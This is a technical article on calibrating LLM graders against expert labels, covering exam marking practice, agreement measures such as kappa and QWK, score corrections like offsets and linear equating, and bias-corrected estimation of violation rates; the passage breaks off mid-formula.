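# Calibrating LLM graders against expert labels when the rubric is opaque or changing

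## What is calibrated, and against what

Language models now mark exam answers and check contracts, loan applications and social media posts against written rules, work that used to need a qualified reader. A model in this role is usually called a *judge*, and the rules it grades by are its *rubric*, which may be a mark scheme, a set of level descriptors or a policy text. A judge can misread an answer, or read it well and still mark it two points lower than any examiner would. So before people act on a judge's verdicts, they calibrate it. They compare a sample of its verdicts with *expert labels*, the marks or verdicts that qualified people gave the same cases, and then adjust the judge, or the figures they compute from its output, to fit those labels.

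Calibration is simplest when the judge reads the same complete rules as the experts, the experts agree with one another, and nothing changes afterwards. In practice, experts often rely on unwritten criteria, and rules, models and caseloads change after calibration.

### An exam answer and a policy clause

An examiner in England reads a student's answer against the mark scheme and awards it 6 marks out of 10. An LLM judge awards the same answer 4. How much room a mark scheme leaves for such a gap depends on its type. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes the main types. An objective scheme gives the single correct answer, and the marker checks for a match. A points-based scheme lists elements that earn credit, and the marker counts those present. A levels-based scheme describes levels of performance, and the marker picks the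 level that fits best, then chooses a mark within its range. Levels-based schemes are analytic if they describe each aspect of the answer separately, and holistic if one description covers everything.

Nearly all the academic judgment in a multiple-choice question goes into writing the question and its key, while much of the judgment in a long essay happens during marking, where an LLM grader has far more room to differ from the examiner. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, so for qualifications in England an LLM grader has to work alongside examiners, for instance by checking their marking.

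The second case is a company lawyer checking a non-disclosure agreement against an internal playbook of acceptable terms. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a system for this job and divides the work into four steps, in which the reviewer interprets the wording, identifies the company's role in the agreement, looks for the relevant safeguard and decides whether the result breaches policy. The evaluation covered 95 guidelines and five real contracts, or 475 checks if every guideline applies to every contract.

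*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sorts grading criteria into binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels) and nominal (categories with no order). Each criterion can carry a weight, which is negative for a penalty. In these terms, a points-based mark scheme and a policy playbook are both lists of binary criteria. One of the paper's test sets breaks four college chemistry questions into 27 yes-or-no criteria, and a judge working through them does much the same thing as the lawyer with the playbook. A levels-based mark is ordinal and needs different statistics.

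### How experts produce the labels

Exam boards use reference marks agreed by senior examiners, not an examiner's first impression. According to Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), senior examiners meet before marking starts, mark a selection of real scripts and agree a "true score" for each. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) calls this the "definitive mark". At the same meeting, the senior examiners amend the mark scheme if the students' answers show that it needs changing. The final rubric therefore depends partly on the answers, and a judge that received only the first draft would be working from different rules.

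The other examiners then go through standardisation, the training that brings them to a common standard. *Online standardisation*, also from Ofqual, describes a familiarisation phase with a provisional mark scheme, a practice phase in which examiners can see the definitive mark and the reasons for it, and a qualification phase that determines whether they may start marking. When Ofqual visited the boards in 2013, those that specified a minimum number of qualifying scripts for on-screen marking required between five and ten.

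Checks continue during live marking. Boards mix pre-marked answers, or "seeds", into each examiner's workload. In 2013 the rate was about one in twenty. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) confirms that most boards still do this for on-screen marking, and that an examiner whose marks are far from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain. In some of the more subjective subjects, two boards also had a second examiner mark about 5 to 10% of items, and a senior examiner adjudicated if the two marks were too far apart.

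Many boards treated marks as too far apart only when they differed by more than a set tolerance, which was up to 6% of the total marks and could be zero in mathematics. On a 50-mark paper, 6% is three marks. If a judge's mark is three away from the definitive mark on such a paper, a board might accept that difference from a human examiner, but it would count as wrong under exact agreement.

Compliance work has no equally settled routine. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, trained six legal experts on the relevant articles. Three of them reviewed each excerpt of technical documentation, and a law graduate checked the quality of the labels. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) instead wrote the rules as functions, using figures quoted from the clauses, and worked backward from them to generate synthetic applications whose correct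 answers were already known. Human annotators then labelled cases from the documents alone. They were supposed to discuss their disagreements before an adjudicator ruled, but the team skipped this step to save time and sent every disagreement straight to the adjudicator.

Labels taken from ordinary casework are weaker than either. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports a test on 11 loan applications with 13 known exceptions to bank policy, of which the model flagged 11. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as compliant because the application had already declared it. That is an error if the label was supposed to record every exception, but not if it was supposed to record only undeclared ones. The model also correctly found exceptions, such as missing collateral, that nobody had marked before. Scoring against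 the old records alone would have counted these as false alarms.

According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the usual practice when several experts label the same case is to merge their ratings into one "gold" label. A two-to-one vote and a unanimous one then produce the same label, even though disagreement among experts limits how closely any judge can match them.

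### Splitting the labels

Expert labels should be split into a *calibration set*, used to adjust the judge or correct its results, and a *held-out set*, used only to test the outcome. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) fit a function from the judge's raw signals to the human marks on 200 labelled examples, freeze it, and measure agreement on answers not used in the fitting. Without the split, a flexible enough function could reproduce the quirks of those 200 answers and show high agreement even if it did poorly on new ones.

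A label is used up when it helps fit a formula, appears as an example in the judge's prompt, or is consulted by someone rewording the instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch draw their prompt examples from a separate training split and balance the verdicts among them, so that the examples do not skew how often the judge gives each verdict. On the chemistry questions, five such examples raised agreement with the human graders from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 held-out decisions. Of these decisions, 54 improved and 32 got worse, which a test on the prompt examples themselves could not have revealed.

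In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, no replaced clause appears in both the development and test cases, so tuning on a clause cannot help the judge on that same clause in the test. A random split of documents could put the same clause in both sets, which would make the test too easy for a judge that will be used on new clauses.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends a pilot set that combines a random sample with deliberately hard cases, because hard cases reveal weaknesses early. A plain average over this mixed set will misstate agreement on ordinary work, so the random sample needs its own agreement figure. The paper also warns against assuming, without a fresh check, that a judge validated in one setting will work in another.

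### Three things called calibration

The word has three meanings in this literature, and a judge can be calibrated in one of them and badly off in another.

Matching the experts' scale is the sense of calibration closest to exam practice. It concerns individual marks, and above all *severity*, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines as a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. Here higher severity means lower marks. Exam boards have long corrected human examiners for it. If an examiner is two marks too generous on every script, the board deducts two marks from each. Boards that planned to do this usually withheld feedback after the first sample, because an examiner who heard about the problem would probably change course halfway, and no single correction would then fit the whole batch. Correcting an LLM judge this way likewise works only while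 its error stays the same.

The next meaning concerns a rate computed from many verdicts, such as the share of contracts that breach a policy. Suppose 10 contracts in 100 contain a breach. The judge catches 9 of the 10 (a sensitivity of 90%) and correctly clears 81 of the 90 sound ones (a specificity of 90%). It also wrongly flags the other 9 sound contracts, so the reported breach rate is 18% when the true rate is 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for removing this bias that needs only the judge's error rates, which are estimated from a human-labelled calibration set. The correction changes the reported rate but not the individual verdicts. A judge can also report exactly the right rate despite ten wrong verdicts, if it misses five breaches and wrongly flags five sound contracts.

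Finally, calibration can refer to confidence. If a judge attaches 90% confidence to 200 verdicts, about 180 should be correct. Expected calibration error is a common summary of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Williamson cautions that the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. Correcting the scale or the rate does not fix this mismatch.

### Measuring agreement

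*Exact agreement* is the share of cases in which judge and expert give the same mark or verdict. *Adjacent agreement* also counts marks one point apart. Both measures are easy to understand, but they can make a useless judge look good. If 90 of 100 contracts comply, a judge that passes every contract agrees with the experts 90% of the time and finds no breaches. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges from nine providers, criticises the habit of validating judges by exact agreement because the measure doesn't account for agreement by chance.

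*Cohen's kappa* does make that allowance. In the notation of *Judge's Verdict* (2025),

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. For the judge that passes everything, $P_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as $P_o$, and kappa is 0. The human annotators in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* show how much this can matter. They agreed on the decision in 80% of cases and on the stage that blocked an application in 85%, which looks like nearly the same performance. The kappas were 0.60 and 0.79. Working backward through the formula, chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement on the decision and only about 29% on the stage.

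On a ten-mark scale plain kappa has a drawback, since it treats a one-mark slip and a six-mark blunder alike. *Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) penalises each gap by its square. It was the most common measure in the studies that *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) collected. Hong and colleagues write it as one minus a ratio, here with $E$ for the expected term:

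$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(U-L)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that received mark $i$ from the expert and mark $j$ from the judge. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the judge's marks were shuffled at random among the answers. $U$ and $L$ are the top and bottom of the scale. A gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than shuffling gives 0.

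Two simpler measures are expressed in marks. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between the judge's mark and the expert's. *Mean signed error* is the average gap with its direction included. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) computes it as the judge's mark minus the human one, so a negative value means a severe judge. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures only how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the expert's.

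### Why one number is not enough

Suppose experts score five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of ten. Judge A scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and Judge B gives every answer 6.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Adjacent agreement | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 1.2 |
| Mean signed error | −2 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | undefined |
| QWK | 0.5 | 0 |
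| Same pass/fail result, pass mark 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Judge B is better by most of these measures. It is closer to the experts on average, shows no bias, and gets more pass/fail decisions right. But it gives all five answers the same mark, so its marks carry no information about which answers are better. Judge A puts the answers in exactly the right order but marks each one two marks too low. Adding two marks to each of its scores would make it match the experts perfectly. No rule for converting marks can help judge B, because the five answers would still all get the same mark.

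QWK ranks judge A above judge B, which is the sensible order. The average squared gap for judge A is 4, against 8 if its marks were shuffled, which gives 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. For judge B both figures are 2, which gives 0. But a QWK of 0.5 does not show what kind of error a judge makes. A judge C that marked the same five answers 6, 5, 4, 8 and 7 would also score 0.5, with the right average but a muddled order, and adding or subtracting the same amount from every mark would only lower its QWK. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) repeats the common rule of thumb that a QWK above 0.70 is acceptable. Judges A and C both fall below that threshold, but only judge A can be corrected by adding the same number to every mark.

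*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) gives other reasons for caution with QWK. The statistic depends on the distribution of marks and the definition of the scale, and its squared penalty may not match what the rubric means. QWK penalizes a two-mark gap inside one level of a mark scheme as much as one that crosses into the next level, though a teacher might care much more about the latter.

For these reasons, careful evaluations report several measures. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, uses correlations to compare rankings, mean absolute error to measure distance from human scores, and Cohen's kappa to measure agreement at the pass mark, because a judge with a constant offset can correlate highly with human scores and still be far from them. For yes-or-no verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend reporting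 the confusion matrix alongside any single coefficient. The matrix counts each combination of expert and judge verdicts, so readers can calculate sensitivity and specificity from it. They also ask evaluators to report how often the judge declined to give a verdict and how those cases were handled, since dropping them measures a different quantity from counting them as failures.

### What can break a calibration

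A good result on a held-out set applies to one judge, one rubric, one group of experts and one mix of cases. Six conditions can undermine it.

- **Hidden criteria:** the judge sees only part of the rubric or none of it, or the experts apply standards that nobody has written down, which makes the rubric *opaque*.
- **Misapplied rules:** the judge has the full text of the clause and still applies it wrongly, for instance by overlooking an exception.
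- **Disagreement:** qualified people give the same case different labels, sometimes because the instructions allow more than one correct rating, a situation known as *rating indeterminacy*.
- **Label drift:** experts would now label the same answer or contract differently, because the rules or their reading of them have changed.
- **Judge change:** the judge's own scoring moves, because of a new model version or a new prompt.
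- **Case shift:** rules and judge stay as they were, but the mix of cases changes, as when a judge tuned on short answers starts to receive long ones.

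## Putting a judge's marks on the experts' scale

A judge given the same complete rubric as the examiners can still mark more harshly or leniently than they do. It may also use too little of the mark scale, which is called *scale compression*. Compression often comes with *central tendency*, which means favouring middling marks, so that weak answers score too high and strong ones too low. If the error is consistent, a few dozen expert-marked answers are enough to estimate a correction.

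### Harsh judges and lenient ones

Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026 measured how severely 12 LLM judges from four providers marked 2,377 essays. The hypotheses and decision rules were fixed before the data came in. The essays were 977 practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of American school writing. On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on average marked 30 points above the human reference and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points on the same essays.

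Their correlations with the human marks were .50 and .53. All 12 judges fell between .47 and .56, so correlation would have been almost no help in choosing among them.

Trained human raters differ far less than the judges do. Each ASAP essay has marks from two raters, whose averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it. That comparison is a little unfair, since it sets the range across 11 judges (one had become unavailable) against the difference between only two raters. Measured by standard deviation, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. The ENEM reference is weaker because it comes from websites that correct practice essays and publish only one set of marks for each essay. This makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the distance between judges.

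Eleven of the 12 judges were harsh on ENEM, and all 11 were harsh on ASAP. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found mostly the opposite when they had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university under four prompting conditions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the model's average was above the human average of 66.1, although one of those differences was not significant.

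The exception involved GPT-5.1, which averaged 3.6 marks below the human average when it had only the rubric and the essay. When it marked the same essays with the same rubric one after another in a single chat, it averaged 7.3 marks above, a shift of nearly 11 marks.

In the audit, asking for one overall ENEM mark instead of five part-marks also shifted severity, by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the judge. Rewording the rubric left the ranking of judges by severity largely unchanged in Portuguese but not in English. Calling LLM judges either harsh or lenient is therefore a poor generalisation, and severity needs measuring again whenever the prompt, the rubric or the set of essays changes.

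### Marks drawn to the middle

Compression is another reason for studies to disagree about severity, because a judge that compresses marks toward the middle will look harsh on a strong cohort and lenient on a weak one. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with examiners on 761 psychology essays that students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan had submitted for their degrees. Every model gave essays with a human mark of 75 several marks fewer, on average, and essays with a 50 several more. Model and human marks agreed on average for essays that examiners had marked somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s.

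OpRaise also scored how much of the examiners' spread each model preserved, with 1 meaning all of it. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. The narrowing looks even more extreme in the bioscience study. Kay and colleagues' fitted model predicts a judge's mark of about 66 for an essay that the human marker gave 50, and about 67 for one that the marker gave 80.

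Some of this is regression to the mean. When one marker gives a set of essays 80, some of those marks are generous, and a second grader of any kind would tend to score those essays lower. The effect should be strong in the bioscience study, where each essay had a single marker and the researchers picked essays to cover a wide range of that marker's scores. Noise in the human marks also inflates their spread. Suppose 60% of the variance in examiners' marks reflects the essays and the rest is marking error. A judge that scored every essay at its true quality would then have a spread √0.6, or 0.77, times the examiners'. On that assumption, Gemini's 0.47 is concerning but Claude's 0.82 is not.

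In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges' marks on ENEM averaged 62 points above the reference for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Regression to the mean could partly explain this compression. To control for that, the audit used ASAP, which has two independent raters, grouping essays by the first rater's mark and comparing the judges' marks with the second's. The compression persisted on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on another, and reversed on a set of long narratives. Compression is therefore a real fault, but it varies by essay set, so it is worth testing for before correcting.

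### Offset, straight line, percentiles

The simplest correction is the *mean offset*, which exam boards already use on human examiners. It subtracts the judge's average mark on the calibration set from the experts' average and adds the difference to every mark the judge gives. This corrects the judge's overall severity but not compression, where its marks span a narrower range than the experts'.

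*Linear equating* corrects both. With $m_E$ and $s_E$ for the mean and standard deviation of the expert marks, and $m_J$ and $s_J$ for the judge's, a judge's mark $x$ becomes

$$\hat{y} = m_E + \frac{s_E}{s_J}\,(x - m_J)$$

A mark one standard deviation above the judge's average becomes a mark one standard deviation above the experts' average. An ordinary regression line has the same form, but its slope is $r\,s_E/s_J$ instead of $s_E/s_J$, where $r$ is the correlation between judge and experts, and $s_E$ and $s_J$ are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's marks. The weaker the correlation, the closer regression keeps every mark to the experts' average.

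On five example answers, the experts average 60 with a standard deviation of 14.1, and the judge averages 50 with a standard deviation of 7.1. The correlation between their marks is 0.8. These figures give an offset of +10, an equating slope of 2 and a regression slope of 1.6. The last row gives the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap from the expert mark.

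| Answer | Expert | Judge | Offset | Linear equating | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| RMSE | | 13.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 |

Regression has the smallest error because it is built to minimise squared error, but its marks remain bunched, from 44 to 76. Linear equating restores the experts' full range of 40 to 80, and in doing so it also stretches the judge's mistakes. Answer D had the right mark after the offset and is ten marks too high after equating. For a judge with compressed marks, equating gives a lower RMSE than the offset only if

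$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{s_J}{s_E}\right)$$

which here means a correlation above 0.75. Below that, restoring the spread costs accuracy.

*Equipercentile mapping* replaces the straight line with a curve that matches percentiles. If the judge gave 48 or less to 30% of the calibration answers, and the experts gave 52 or less to 30%, then a judge's 48 becomes a 52. Repeating this along the scale gives a curve that can stretch the top of the range more than the bottom, which suits a judge that compresses some parts of the scale more than others. The curve is least certain at the ends of the scale, where a calibration set has few answers and where degree classes and failures are often decided.

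### What 100 marked essays can repair

Sunkavalli tried these corrections on the ENEM essays. The test was a later addition to the registered plan, so it counts as exploratory. Each run drew a calibration set of up to 100 essays, fitted the correction on that set and applied it to 400 other essays. The audit averaged 200 such runs across the judges.

| Correction | Essays used to fit it | Held-out RMSE, in points |
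|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays achieved most of what 100 did. The offset and linear methods differed by no more than the run-to-run variation. The audit's figures suggest that equipercentile mapping did poorly mainly because it restored the full range of marks with a weakly correlated judge, rather than because of overfitting, which is the audit's explanation. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 180 points for the human marks and about 138 for a typical judge, with a correlation near .52. With these values, a regression line would give an RMSE of about 154, so the method labelled linear equating looks like regression. Matching the spreads would give about 177 even with unlimited calibration data, close to the 178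 for equipercentile mapping. By the inequality above, restoring the range would have beaten the offset only with a correlation above about .88.

A standard deviation of 180 also means that giving every essay the average human mark would produce an RMSE of 180. The typical judge's RMSE was higher than that before correction, and the best correction brought it to about 14% below 180.

The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. Amazon's Nova Lite marked 148 points low on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were false fails, which the human reference passed but Nova Lite failed. An offset estimated from 100 essays cut false fails to 10%, but it also lifted essays that should have failed, so false passes rose from 1% to 16%. Overall, wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26% of essays, still far too many for a judge working alone. Equipercentile mapping produced 14% false fails and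 14% false passes, so the pass rate was right but 28% of decisions were wrong.

These remaining errors are disagreements about particular essays, which an offset cannot correct. Mean squared error is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps around that average. In the five-answer example, the judge's mean squared error of 190 consists of 100 from marking ten marks too low on average and 90 from the variance. The offset removes only the 100. For example, the experts put answer B above answer A, but the judge puts A above B, and any rule that turns higher judge's marks into higher final marks will keep the judge's order.

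Averaging several readings from the same judge does not help much either, because it makes the mark steadier without correcting the judge's consistent errors. For nine of the 12 judges in the audit, a single reading already met the usual standard of reliability.

### Calibrating through the prompt

An evaluator can try to change how the judge marks instead of converting the marks afterwards, for example by putting expert-marked answers in the prompt. This helped slightly on the chemistry questions described earlier. Kay and colleagues gave their models human marks in one condition and human marks with written feedback in another. The gains were modest and inconsistent. With both marks and feedback, GPT-4o still averaged 5.2 marks above the human marker, an error that subtraction would have removed. Both models also kept compressing the scale.

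Prompts can also describe the expected marks. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, report how the OpRaise team tested this on 153 of the essays. They varied three parts of the prompt, with three options for each:

- **Rubric:** none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Expected marks:** nothing, the share of essays likely to fall in each degree class, or those shares plus a warning that language models bunch marks in the middle.
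- **Procedure:** give a mark directly, assess separate aspects and combine them, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

That makes 27 prompts, and with three models 81 conditions. The best one was different at each university, which the paper leaves unnamed.

| University | Best condition | RMSE, best | RMSE, worst | RMSE, cohort average for every essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
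| A | Gemini: full rubric, shares and warning, direct mark | 5.84 | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT: full rubric, no expected marks, class first | 9.74 | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini: no rubric, shares and warning, direct mark | 6.40 | 10.19 | 7.02 |

The worst prompts made a frontier model less accurate than giving every essay the same mark. At university C the best prompt contained no rubric at all, perhaps because the examiners there follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. But with about 50 essays per university, some of these differences will be due to chance. The team picked the best and worst prompts using the same essays it scored them on, so the gaps between them are upper limits. The finding that models respond to different parts of the prompt is somewhat firmer. The choice of rubric accounted for 57% of the variation between Gemini's prompts, while for GPT and Claude the procedure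 mattered most.

OpRaise then applied each model's best prompt to all 761 essays and averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. Degree classes here are the UK bands, from First down to Fail.

| University | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
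| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

These totals include the 153 essays used to choose the prompts, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. Cambridge's QWK is close to what would be expected between two human essay markers, and the other two are lower. Cambridge and Nottingham have the same average gap, but the models rank Nottingham's essays less accurately.

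The marks were still compressed after both the explicit warning and the averaging. Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges, but these judges shared the same errors. Each pair of models agreed with a QWK above 0.74, higher than the QWK between the combined marks and the examiners' marks at any of the universities. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that their marks are right.

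More elaborate prompting can make an LLM grader less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five prompting methods across five models and four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, which puts the original rubric into a single prompt, did best overall. Another method was DSPy, a program that searches automatically for better instructions and examples. To conserve scarce expert labels, the team tuned DSPy on synthetic answers. One model wrote each answer to fit a target score, another model graded it, and a person did a final check.

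DSPy's prompts had a higher error than the plain rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, though sometimes only slightly. On the school essays, GPT-4o's average error rose from 12% of the scale to 33%. Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting to the synthetic answers, which seems likely, since a prompt tuned to marks produced by models may not reproduce an examiner's marks. None of the five methods fitted a conversion from the judge's marks to real expert marks, so the study supports using plain prompts but is not evidence against correcting the marks afterwards.

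### A locked rubric with a fitted mapping

Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria also failed at RAND, doing worse than the plain rubric in all ten comparisons. Yet Hong and colleagues' RULERS system, built on much the same idea, raised agreement substantially. The difference may lie in how they used the answers on the smaller criteria.

RULERS works in three stages. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items grouped under a few traits, such as evidence or organisation. The system then locks the checklist so that the judge applies the same criteria to every essay instead of reinterpreting the rubric each time.

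Next, the judge scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies supporting quotations, which a program checks against the essay. The trait score is calculated from the share of available points the essay earns. If a trait has five items and the judge scores them 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the essay earns 6 of 10 points, or 0.6, which becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

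The last stage fits these scores to human marks on 200 essays. It uses *ridge regression*, which limits the size of the coefficients to avoid overfitting a small sample. The inputs are the trait scores, the essay's length and the judge's stated confidence, along with their squares and products. Equipercentile mapping then converts the result to the human scale. In the paper's worked example, an essay with trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3 gets a final score of 4, which matches its human mark.

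Unlike an offset, this formula can change the order of the essays. If examiners care more about evidence than about spelling, the regression can give evidence more weight, so two essays with the same average trait score can get different marks. It can therefore remove some of the disagreement that correcting a single overall mark cannot.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, asking directly for a mark gave a QWK of 0.46 on 7,421 held-out school essays. Applying the same fitting procedure to those direct marks raised the QWK to 0.54, and the full system reached 0.71. On summaries of online posts, the full system reached 0.40 and the fitted direct marks 0.37, a difference within the margin of error. With only 100 calibration examples, the fitted direct marks scored higher than the full system on the summaries.

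Hong and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on the locked checklist and the checked evidence as well as the fitting. Their comparison cannot quite establish this, because the regression used one number for the direct marks but several for RULERS, including essay length. Removing the lock lowered QWK on the school essays from 0.71 to 0.68, and removing the evidence had about the same effect, but both drops were smaller than the uncertainty in the resulting scores. A fairer test would give the regression the essay's length and several trait scores from an ordinary prompt. Length needs particular care because the models in OpRaise already gave longer essays higher marks, while the examiners' marks had almost no relation to length.

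## Estimating pass and violation rates from judge verdicts

Sometimes a judge is used only to estimate a rate, such as the share of a bank's loan files that breach policy or the share of exam candidates who would pass. This section treats a violation as the positive verdict, so sensitivity is the share of violations the judge flags and specificity is the share of compliant cases it clears. The pass rate is 100% minus the violation rate.

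### The correction formula

Let θ be the true violation rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge correctly flags a share $θq_1$ of all cases and wrongly flags a share $(1-θ)(1-q_0)$, so the rate it reports is

$$p = θq_1 + (1-θ)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$θ = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

The judge in the earlier contract example had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it flagged 18% of contracts. The formula gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08/0.8 = 10%, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

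In this example, sound contracts far outnumber breaches, so false alarms outnumber misses and the raw rate is too high. If more than half the contracts breached policy, the same judge's raw rate would be too low.

The denominator is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags compliant cases at the same rate as violations. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.25 when J is 0.8 and 5 when J is 0.2.

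The same method works for grades. The two error rates become a table showing how often the judge awards each grade for each true grade, and inverting the table lets us estimate the share of work at each true grade. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates this with 1,000 papers, a six-point scale and a judge biased toward the middle grades. Of these papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that rating to 312 on average. The correction lowered the estimate to 265, although the corrected counts varied more from run to run. The table also needs enough expert-labelled cases at every grade, which is expensive for rare grades.

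### How wide the interval is

All three inputs to the formula are estimates. The reported rate comes from $n$ judge verdicts, sensitivity from $m_1$ expert-labelled violations, and specificity from $m_0$ expert-labelled compliant cases. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-θ)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + θ^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

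and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. Small calibration sets need an adjustment, because a judge that happens to make no mistakes on eight violations would otherwise appear to have a sensitivity of exactly 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. In its simulations, with 1,000 judge verdicts and 200 labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals built from the judge's raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

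Running the judge on more cases shrinks only the first term. Suppose the judge checks 10,000 contracts, and experts also label a random 200 of them and find a breach in 20. The corrected rate is 10%, plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. Unlimited further verdicts would reduce that margin only to 5.2 points.

Most of the uncertainty here comes from specificity, because 90% of the contracts are sound. Labelling 100 breaches and 100 sound contracts instead would widen the margin to 6.7 points. The paper suggests labelling about ten cases of each kind as a pilot, then using the pilot's error rates and the judge's raw rate to decide how many more of each to collect.

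If the experts ignored the judge and counted the breaches in their 200 contracts, the margin would be 4.2 points. The corrected estimate from 10,000 contracts is therefore less precise than the experts' count from 200. By the paper's formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate than the human count only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. A judge with sensitivity and specificity both below about 85% never does. The paper tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two model answers. None was accurate enough to improve on the human count, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

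### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same data without dividing by J. It takes the judge's rate on the large set and subtracts the difference between the judge's and experts' rates on the calibration set. If the judge flags 36 of the 200 labelled contracts and the experts flag 20, the difference is 8 points, so a judge rate of 18% on the large set gives an estimate of 10%.

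A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' count instead:

$$\hat{θ} = \bar{y} + λ\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{cal}})$$

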